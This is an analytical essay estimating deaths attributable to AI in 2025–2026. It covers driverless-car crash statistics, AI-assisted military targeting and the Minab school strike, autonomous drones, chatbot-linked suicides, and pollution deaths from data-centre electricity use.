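An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. At least two people died in crashes involving driverless cars before the end of June 2026. Even if there were only two, chance alone would produce two or fewer deaths 42% of the time when three are expected.

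The national rate may be the wrong benchmark, since Waymo drives on city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash separately. At this rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to be in about six fatal crashes, and they would be in two or fewer by chance only 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

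A fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death for us to be 95% confident that it beats the national rate. At that rate, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of no deaths in *m* hundred million miles is e^(−1.10 × *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.72. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but with at least one death.

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistical test of deaths. It points to simulations in which its software replaced one of the drivers in real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations can only test the software on crashes that humans have had, not on new kinds that the software might cause.

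The figure for crashes with a serious injury or death is probably the best substitute for a death rate. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This count may miss some, because Waymo classifies severity from police reports and can't always get them in time. The example below assumes a death rate one fifth that of human drivers, which is more cautious than the 95% reduction.

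### How gross deaths could rise while fewer people die

Going by the department's figures, Americans drove about 3.33 trillion miles in 2025. Over 10% of that distance, or 333 billion miles, crashes with human drivers would kill about 3,660 people. If driverless cars drove those miles instead, at one fifth of the human death rate, about 730 people would die. The public would see 730 deaths a year in crashes involving AI, even though about 2,930 fewer people would die overall.

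In general:

*gross deaths = 36,640 × share of miles × safety ratio*

*lives saved = 36,640 × share of miles × (1 − safety ratio)*

The safety ratio is the driverless death rate divided by the human one. The table gives gross deaths first, then lives saved:

| Driverless share of US miles | Ratio of 1/20 | Ratio of 1/5 | Ratio of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18; 350 | 73; 290 | 180; 180 |
| 10% | 180; 3,500 | 730; 2,900 | 1,800; 1,800 |
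| 50% | 920; 17,400 | 3,700; 14,700 | 9,200; 9,200 |

These totals assign each death to the miles of a single car. Counting every fatal crash that involves a driverless car would give a somewhat higher number, because some crashes involve several cars. Driverless cars would cause far fewer deaths than these totals. If the 16% from the IIHS study also holds for fatal crashes, which nobody has tested, the driverless car would be a main contributor to only about 115 of the 730 deaths.

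Deaths caused by driverless cars could rise a hundredfold while the cars still drove less than 1% of US miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, a yearly pace of around 200 million, or 0.006% of US miles. If its safety stayed the same, deaths would rise tenfold when it reached 0.06% of US miles and a hundredfold at 0.6%. Waymo drove about 40 million miles in 2024, a fifth of its current pace. If its mileage kept growing fivefold every two years, it would grow tenfold in about three years and a hundredfold in about six.

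It would take far more driving to raise the total for all AI by much. If we replace the earlier car figures with Tesla's 12 deaths a year and add about two a year for driverless cars, the high estimate of recorded deaths rises from about 40 to about 50. The low estimate rises from six to eight if we again count a quarter of the Tesla deaths and none of the driverless-car deaths.

Suppose driverless cars had one fifth of the human death rate and all other AI deaths stayed constant. Starting from the high estimate, which includes every linked death, AI deaths would rise tenfold if driverless cars took over about 6% of US miles, and a hundredfold if they took over about 68%. The shares are almost the same for the low estimate if we count only 16% of driverless deaths, because the baseline is smaller by roughly the same proportion. Total road deaths would fall by about 1,800 a year with a tenfold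 rise in AI deaths, and by about 20,000 with a hundredfold rise.

Driver assistance could also raise the total, and there is no assurance that it saves lives. Tesla reported 207 Level 2 crashes for May 2026, a monthly record, according to Anderson's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*. The record could reflect more driving or worse driving, and without mileage figures nobody outside the company can tell which.

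### What could break the calculation

The example assumes that a ratio measured on city streets would hold across the country. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where a mistake at 65 miles per hour is more likely to kill. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit above 45. The cities in the data also get hardly any snow.

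Early experience on freeways gives some reason for concern. Between April 11 and May 18, 2026, 13 Waymos reportedly entered closed or active freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page. If driverless cars were only half as deadly as human drivers once they used every kind of road, gross deaths at a 10% share would be 1,800 instead of 730. Driverless cars would still save lives as long as they were less deadly than human drivers.

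Robotaxis would also save fewer lives if they increased the total amount of driving. At one fifth of the human death rate per mile, they would save no lives if they drove five miles for every mile they replaced. Cheap rides and empty trips between passengers are unlikely to add that much driving, but any they add would increase deaths in robotaxi crashes.

Another assumption is that companies can fix dangerous faults once they find them. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the new software was on all its cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA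 opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. The case is still worrying because a child crossing in front of a bus relies on every car to stop, and a fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet.

A faulty update could do more damage in less time. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. An update may not have caused the shutdown, but a faulty one could create a similar danger.

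If driverless cars drove 10% of US miles at one fifth of the human death rate, about two people a day would die in their crashes. If an update made every car 100 times as deadly, about 200 people a day would die, which would cancel a year's savings of 2,930 lives in about 15 days. At 1,000 times as deadly, it would take a day and a half. A company that tried each update on a few cars first, and could stop the fleet safely within minutes, would probably avoid most of those deaths. We can't estimate how likely such a failure is from an average over years without one.

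## Deaths from AI-assisted targeting and autonomous weapons

The working definition covers the deaths of soldiers and civilians in war, but the baseline so far leaves them out. Armies publish much less than Waymo does, so most of the evidence comes from leaks, testimony and outside investigators.

### From surveillance data to a strike

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that the Pentagon launched in 2017. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the journalist Katrina Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war", a map whose white dots show what is at each spot and whether it is friend or foe. The path from raw data to a strike has roughly five steps:

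1. Satellites, drones, radars and human informants supply data. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies records of known military sites.
2. Software combines these sources and marks objects and places that may be worth attacking. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helps to find such points but doesn't create targets directly, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.
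3. Maven picks out the top-priority targets and helps to choose weapons for them, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes.
4. Intelligence officers check the targets. If the agency's records are old, they are supposed to compare them with newer imagery. The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.
5. A commander approves or rejects each target, and a crew carries out the strike.

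People make the decisions in the last two steps, but the software affects how much time they have. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. He said AI had helped compress work that used to take hours or days into seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by an Air Force officer. Someone with an hour to check a building can look for a playground in the satellite pictures, but a minute leaves time for little more than confirming that the database lists the building as a military site.

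How much the software contributes also depends on the target. The military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. A fixed building that has been in the files for years is a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance. For such a target, recognition matters less than whether the file is accurate.

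A human decides to launch an autonomous drone, but if the drone loses radio contact and then picks its own target, nobody checks the particular person or vehicle it attacks.

### Testimony about Gaza

Israel has for years used systems called Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets. Much of the public evidence about them comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. In 2024 he reported in +972 Magazine that six of them said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, and that the army knew that about 10% of the marks were wrong.

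In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary in which officers describe using AI to watch and kill people in Gaza, including civilians. According to Reason's *AI Is Already Killing People* (2026), the Israeli military denies the allegations but has opened an investigation into the leaking of classified material to the filmmakers. The investigation suggests that some of the material is genuine, but doesn't confirm the officers' claims about AI.

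If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. We can't estimate how many deaths this caused without knowing how many of them the army attacked and how many it would have attacked without Lavender. Tuovinen finds it hard to tell how much of the controversy is about AI and how much about the high rate of civilian deaths in Gaza. An army that accepts many civilian deaths per strike will kill many civilians whether a person or a program draws up the target list.

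### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and they struck more than 13,000 within 38 days. In a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, Hudson gives a total of 13,500 strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them.

"Supported" could mean that Maven found a missile launcher nobody had noticed, or that it displayed an airfield everyone knew about. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude doesn't create targets directly.

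The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab on the first morning. A preliminary military inquiry concluded that the US was responsible, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). President Trump later said, in June, that he didn't think it was. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings in late November.

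Reports of the death toll vary. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that evening that there were at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards. American news reports in March gave figures of at least 165 or at least 175, and a CNN report carried by KEYT cites Iranian state media for a total of 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults.

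Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, probably has the most reliable count because it counted the dead by name. According to AP (2026), Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and put the total at between 157 and 168. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and US databases still listed the whole compound as military. Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.

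Three sources told CNN that senior officials had also received more recent warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. A former Pentagon official told AP that the cuts had also stopped updates to the no-strike list, which was already out of date.

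AI's role is harder to establish. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven didn't flag the school. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

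Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, and former officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. The IBTimes UK headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) therefore goes too far. The leaks describe reliance on AI as one of several failures.

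Under the working definition, AI caused these deaths if the victims would have lived had the US planned the attack without Maven, and that may depend on timing. The strike came on a school day. After bombs fell on Tehran, staff had begun phoning parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 that morning state media announced that schools across the country were closing. A strike a day later would probably have hit a nearly empty school. Even if the old database entry meant that the US would have bombed the site eventually, the children may have died because the target list was ready so soon.

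But a staff that could prepare only 200 targets for the first day might still have included the site as a naval base, with the same mistake in its file. Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority.

### Drones that choose their own targets

By September 2026, Russia and Ukraine had both spent months rolling out drones that use AI to choose targets when they lose radio contact with their pilots, according to Reason. Drones often lose contact because both armies jam radio signals heavily.

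It is easier to show that AI caused a death when software guides a drone that has lost contact with its pilot than when a strike is planned with Maven. Without the software, the drone would usually crash or miss, so anyone it killed after losing contact would probably have survived the attack. The army might have sent another drone, but that one might also have missed. There is no count of these deaths. An attack drone usually destroys itself, and people on the ground can't easily tell whether a pilot was still in control.

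The number of deaths may have been small until recently. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) leave the final decision to a human. But this was in March, before the rollout that Reason describes.

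Older claims about autonomous attacks are weaker. The claim that Kargu-2 drones attacked people in Libya in 2020 without human control comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel said that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had done so in a particular attack or that anyone had died as a result. Tuovinen therefore writes only that this was "allegedly" the first time a fully autonomous weapon attacked people. The case is important in debates about autonomous weapons, but it adds no deaths to the baseline.

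### Would the same people have died without AI?

AI could add deaths in war, replace deaths that human planners would have caused anyway, or prevent some.

AI-assisted targeting may add deaths by letting armies attack more targets. Airwars found that more sites were hit in the first days of the Iran war than at the start of other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza. Mistakes can grow faster than strikes if each target gets less checking. Suppose an army has staff for 1,000 hours of checking a day. If it attacks 100 targets a day, it can spend ten hours on each and might get 1% wrong, or one target. If software lets it attack 1,000 targets a day, it has one hour for each. If the error rate then rises to 3%, it will hit 30 wrong targets a day.

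Steven Feldstein, a former US official, similarly argues in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have so little time to review targets that mistakes are inevitable. He adds that a design flaw can do outsized damage because the software handles so much of the targeting.

Targets can run out, though. By July 2026 Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list in Iran was mostly exhausted. An army that works through the same list in 40 days instead of 100 kills people sooner, but not necessarily more of them. The working definition counts deaths that AI brings forward, so it will show a larger effect than comparing total deaths at the end of a war.

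People who think AI mostly replaces human error can point to a long record of mistakes made without it. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Lawfare, a national security publication, lists a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Minab strike resembles these cases because old records, ignored warnings and missing staff could have led to it even without AI.

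Past disasters caused by human error are a good reason not to blame every mistake on the newest tool. But a list of them doesn't show how often humans make such mistakes per target, and more targets could lead to more disasters even if the error rate stayed the same.

AI might also prevent deaths, because software can check far more information than people can. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* notes that the school in Minab had its own website. A program could search for similar signs of civilian use at all 1,000 sites on a list. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

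These checks could well save lives in future, but they came too late for Minab. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. So far, there is better evidence of AI saving lives on the military's own side. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

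More than one of these arguments can be right at once:

*net effect = (targets with AI × deaths per target with AI) − (targets without AI × deaths per target without AI)*

Suppose AI doubles the number of targets from 6,500 to 13,000 but reduces the deaths per target by 20%, from 1.25 to 1. Total deaths would still rise by 60%, from 8,125 to 13,000, so an army could truthfully claim that AI had made its strikes safer even though AI had increased the number of people killed.

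Armies hold most of the data that would answer this question. Planning records from before Maven would show how many targets a staff of a given size could prepare in a day. Maven's logs could show which targets came from old lists, how long people spent on each one and how often they rejected a recommendation. If they almost never rejected one, their approval was probably a formality.

Deaths per target are harder to count because someone has to investigate after each strike. Lewis mainly complains that without this follow-up, nobody can tell whether the tools make things better or worse. If the Pentagon did investigate, it could compare similar strikes before and after Palantir's update. For Minab, the most useful fact would be whether planners had chosen the site as a first-day target before Maven processed it.

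### What war adds to the baseline

The low count assumes that AI caused no deaths in Gaza, Ukraine or Russia, and none in Iran outside Minab. For Minab it assumes a one-in-four chance that the 157 identified victims would have lived if the US had planned its strikes without Maven, which gives about 40 deaths. The one in four is a judgement, the same fraction as for the chatbot and car deaths. It allows for the effect of speed but gives more weight to the old database entry and the ignored warnings. (The European Commission's test, which requires a better-than-even chance that the harm was avoidable, would give zero.)

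The high count includes every death linked to AI, as it did for chatbots and cars. If Maven played some part in strikes on 13,000 targets, and those strikes killed an average of one person per target, the count is 13,000. That average is an assumption for illustration. Many targets may have been empty, but a single strike can also kill many people, as one did in Minab. The true number of linked deaths could be higher, because this count leaves out Gaza, the drones in Ukraine and Israel's own strikes on Iran.

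| Deaths per year, around 2025–2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths outside war | 8 | 50 |
| AI-assisted targeting | 40 | 13,000 |
| Total, rounded | about 50 | about 13,000 |

Few people would accept that AI caused all 13,000 deaths. But even a small share of them would exceed all the recorded deaths outside war. The next table shows the number of AI-caused deaths in strikes on 13,000 targets under different assumptions:

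| Average deaths per target | AI caused 1% | AI caused 10% | AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 650 | 3,250 |
| 1 | 130 | 1,300 | 6,500 |
| 2 | 260 | 2,600 | 13,000 |

The smallest figure in the table, 65, exceeds the high count of 50 for chatbots, cars and everything else outside war. The high total is about 260 times the low one, a larger difference than any rise the commenter predicted, and it comes entirely from the choice of assumptions, not from additional deaths.

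Including war also makes the baseline depend heavily on the year. Nearly all the deaths in the high count come from 38 days of bombing, and the toll could be many times lower in a year without a comparable campaign. AI-caused deaths might then fall from their 2026 level even as more armies adopted the technology.

Adoption is growing, but the relevant measure of exposure is the number of targets struck. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command was using Maven by March 2026. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract in November worth about $300 million for five years of access. Because Poland is at peace, its army adds no strikes to the total.

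## Population estimates for chatbots and data-centre pollution

Crash reports, lawsuits and war investigations start from deaths that somebody noticed. AI could also cause deaths by slightly raising a risk that a very large number of people already face. Researchers can't identify these statistical deaths individually, so they have to estimate how many people would die with the AI and how many without it.

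### What lists of cases leave out

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) found 71 news articles about 36 separate cases of psychiatric crises linked to chatbots. Suicide was the most common outcome. Most of the evidence came from chat logs or screenshots, and almost none from police or medical documents.

Hudon warns that these cases lack a denominator, the total number of users needed to calculate a rate. Thirty-six cases would be alarming among 10,000 users but hard to notice among 800 million.

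A denominator alone wouldn't be enough, because some users would have died anyway. Roughly one person in ten worldwide used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Even if the chatbot had no effect on suicide and its users were typical of the population, we would expect about one in ten people who died by suicide to be users, and some of them would have told it about their plans. Lists of cases also leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend.

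### Suicide among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

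These are rough numbers. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many people in danger, and because the condition is so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the count. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. We also can't work out from the weekly figure how many people are affected in a year. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

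Above all, the 1.2 million figure measures exposure, meaning how many people may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Most of them presumably had such thoughts before they opened it. To estimate deaths, we need to know how many users would die by suicide without ChatGPT and how much ChatGPT changes that number.

The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million people would have

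*800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year*

even if ChatGPT had no effect at all. If it raised its users' risk by 1%, it would add about 720 deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would save about 720 people. ChatGPT's users may not have the average risk, since young children don't use it and some countries have much higher suicide rates than others. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000, a 1% change would be about 1,120 deaths. This is a modest correction compared with our ignorance of whether the effect is 1%, 5% or −5%.

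The case records from 2025 link 13 suicides to chatbots. These records are compatible with chatbots having caused only those 13 suicides, an increase of about 0.02%, or 720 extra deaths, of which the records would include fewer than one in 50.

### Why a 1% effect is so hard to find

A rise of 720 suicides would be hard to detect and attribute to chatbots. It is larger than the variation expected from chance, which is about 270 in a typical year for a total of 72,000. But national suicide rates often change by a few per cent from one year to the next, for reasons that include unemployment and how coroners classify deaths. Death certificates also don't record whether someone used a chatbot.

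Researchers could instead follow a group of users and a group of similar people who don't use chatbots. The table gives the rough size each group would need for one year, at a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level:

| Increase in suicide risk | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 million |
| 10% | 18 million |
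| 1% | 1.75 billion |

A study of national health records could therefore detect a large effect, but no study of this design could detect a 1% effect on the average user.

The extra deaths would be easier to detect if they were concentrated in a small group. If all 720 happened among the 1.2 million people OpenAI flags, and these were the same people all year, that would be 60 extra deaths per 100,000, nearly seven times the world suicide rate. A much smaller study could find an effect of this size, but only OpenAI knows who these users are, and it would have to match their accounts with death records.

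It would also need a fair comparison. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot are at higher risk than people who ask it for recipes, so researchers who compared the two groups would attribute to ChatGPT problems that its users already had. A change to the product would be a better test. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update, together with other new safeguards, had cut unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide by 65%. If a company gave such an update to some countries several months before others, researchers could check whether suicides among users fell sooner in those countries.

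In OpenAI's safety tests, which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model gave acceptable replies 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so it would be a mistake to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million and conclude that 108,000 people a week get a bad reply. We also don't know how many bad replies lead to a death.

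Even a perfect study of suicide rates would measure only the net effect. If ChatGPT caused 2,000 suicides a year and prevented as many, the rate wouldn't change.

### From electricity to deaths

Data centres can kill people through air pollution from the power plants and generators that supply them. The estimates below use the wider sense of "AI-caused", which includes harm from running the machines.

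*The Unpaid Toll*, a December 2024 paper by researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, estimated that data-centre pollution could cause as many as 1,300 premature deaths a year in the United States by 2030. That figure, reported in Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*, made the risk widely known. Route Fifty's *AI air pollution takes deadly health toll* (2025) gives the underlying range as 940 to 1,590.

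The researchers have since revised the paper and changed its title. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, now estimate 433 deaths in 2023 and either 705 or 1,262 in 2028, depending on how fast demand grows. The figure of about 1,300 has thus survived, but it now belongs to the high-growth scenario and to a date two years earlier. The calculation has four steps:

1. Electricity: US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023. The paper divides this among 14 regions of the power grid.
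2. Emissions: if data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, the paper assigns them 5% of the pollution from its power plants. It then adds emissions from backup diesel generators.
3. Exposure: COBRA, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimates how the pollutants spread and react in the air, and how much they raise pollution in each county. The most important pollutant is PM2.5, particles small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood.
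4. Deaths: COBRA uses results from long-term health studies to convert the extra exposure into deaths.

For PM2.5, the last step has roughly this form:

*extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM))*

Here ΔPM is the rise in PM2.5, in micrograms per cubic metre, and β describes how strongly the death rate responds to it. COBRA uses a β of 0.00639 for its low estimate and 0.01133 for its high one.

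In a city of a million people where 9,000 die each year, if data centres raise PM2.5 by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre, the formula gives 2.9 extra deaths a year with the low β and 5.1 with the high one. This rise is very small compared with the typical PM2.5 level in US cities, which is several micrograms per cubic metre.

The formula assumes that no level of PM2.5 is safe. This matters because American air mostly meets the federal limit already. The assumption has good support. *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026) cites studies of more than 60 million older Americans in which death rates rose with PM2.5 even below the limit.

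### Backup generators

Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them briefly for testing. Han and colleagues assume that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. In *Overestimating data center public health costs*, Mytton called this assumption in the original paper a 30-fold overestimate, because 10% of a year is about 36 days and most generators run for only a few hours a month.

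This objection is mistaken because the 10% refers to the permitted tonnage of pollution, not to hours in the year. Virginia's data centres emitted about 7% of their permitted amount in 2023. Generators account for only 32 of the 433 deaths, and using 7% instead of 10% would lower generator deaths to about 22 and the total to about 423. Mytton's criticism of the original demand forecast was stronger, since the paper used a "medium" scenario from the consultancy McKinsey without explaining why. The new version uses a published range from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

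Generators could cause many more deaths during a long power cut. If those in Virginia emitted their full permitted amount for a year, they would cause roughly ten times the 13 to 19 deaths that Han and colleagues estimate for a normal year. Cork and Dominici made a similar worst-case estimate of 3.4 to 6.5 deaths a year for a single Virginia site with gas turbines as well as diesel generators. They wrote their report for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group.

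### Which power plants respond

The assumption about power plants has a larger effect. In a region that gets half its electricity from coal and half from a nuclear plant already running at full capacity, coal would have to supply all the extra power for a new data centre. Han and colleagues would assign the data centre the region's average mix and so miss about half the pollution it adds.

A death counts as AI-caused only if it would not have happened without AI, so we need to know which power plants burn more fuel because the data centre exists. The average electricity mix doesn't show this, though it is a reasonable way to divide responsibility among everyone who uses electricity.

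In *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated the US grid with and without data centres. Their model covers more than 10,000 generators hour by hour, according to the MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality*. The team estimates 513 deaths from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone in 2023, a total of 650. Han and colleagues attribute 401 deaths to grid electricity in the same year.

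The choice of power plants probably explains a good part of the difference between the two studies, but it may not explain all of it, because they also use different models of the atmosphere. *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* (Edwards, 2026) reports that data centres accounted for 3.8% of US electricity generation but 5.3% of the deaths it caused. On those figures, each unit of their electricity was about 1.4 times as deadly as average. Much of the harm falls far from the data centres, because demand in Virginia can make old coal plants in the Ohio Valley run harder.

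Over several years, the simulation could prove too pessimistic if utilities build solar farms to meet the new demand, or too optimistic if they keep coal plants open for longer, which Han and colleagues note is already happening in some places.

Some data centres now avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the turbines in Mississippi that power Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's AI data centre. Satellite measurements showed about 50% more nitrogen dioxide within 5 km between April and July 2026 than in the two previous years. The researchers estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi.

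Most of these turbines lack the catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides, and those without it emit more than twice as much nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity as the grid plants that would otherwise meet the demand. Yet the turbines may not cause more deaths overall. The study's emission figures imply that the site generates about 5 TWh a year, or 0.85 deaths per TWh, while Han and colleagues' figures imply about 2.3 for grid power. Coal plants emit a lot of sulphur dioxide, which also forms PM2.5, while gas turbines emit very little. The comparison understates the turbines' death rate, because the estimate of 4.4 deaths excludes ozone, the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide and any particles emitted directly from the exhaust.

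### How much of the pollution comes from AI

Data centres also store photos, stream films and process payments. Muller (2026) finds in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* that cryptocurrency mines alone used 20% of US data centres' electricity in 2025, and uses a figure of roughly 15% for AI.

Muller estimates that air pollution from data centres caused $4.59 billion of damage in 2025. The study values each death at about $10 million, which implies roughly 460 deaths. That is close to Han and colleagues' figure for 2023, although data centres used about 40% more electricity in 2025. One possible reason is that Muller used recent data for the main pollutants, whereas the emissions in COBRA reflect regulations as of May 2018.

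| Estimate for US data centres | Year | Deaths, all uses | Deaths from AI at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | 433 | 65 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | 650 | 98 |
| Muller, converted from dollars | 2025 | 460 | 69 |

The figures in the last column are the relevant ones for AI's death toll. They are much smaller than the figures in headlines, and less certain, because few companies publish how much of their electricity goes to AI. None of these studies covers other countries, so the worldwide toll must be higher.

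Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. If total US electricity use stayed at its 2025 level, 11.8% would be about 540 TWh, up from 251 TWh in 2025. If AI accounted for all of that growth, its electricity use would rise from 38 TWh to about 325 TWh. Deaths from it would then rise between eight- and ninefold in five years, assuming the number of deaths per TWh stayed the same. Across the laboratory's range, deaths would rise about six- to thirteenfold.

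A tenfold increase in deaths from this one cause is therefore plausible, even without an accident or malfunction. But the multiple depends heavily on the starting point. If AI already used 30% of data centres' electricity in 2025, the central projection would imply only about a fivefold increase. Cleaner power plants would reduce the increase further.

### Tiny risks and one uncertain factor

Chatbots and data centres both expose hundreds of millions of people to a risk that is tiny for each person. If ChatGPT raised suicide risk by 1%, the extra risk to an average user would be about one in 1.1 million a year. If pollution from AI's electricity causes 69 deaths a year, it adds an annual risk of about one in five million for the average American. Because so many people are exposed, the total number of deaths depends mostly on the added risk per person, which is hard to measure.

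For pollution, that number is β, the strength of the link between PM2.5 and death. When Muller uses a steeper relationship from another health study, the implied toll for all data centres rises from about 460 to about 1,070. Qiang and colleagues' estimate for the Mississippi turbines rises from 4.4 to 8.5 deaths when they use results from a more recent group of American adults. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of two, and decades of research leave little doubt that PM2.5 shortens lives.

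We don't know by what percentage chatbots change suicide risk, or even whether they raise or lower it. The figure of 720 extra deaths only illustrates a 1% increase. It would be wrong to add 720 deaths to the baseline, or to subtract them on the assumption that chatbots help.

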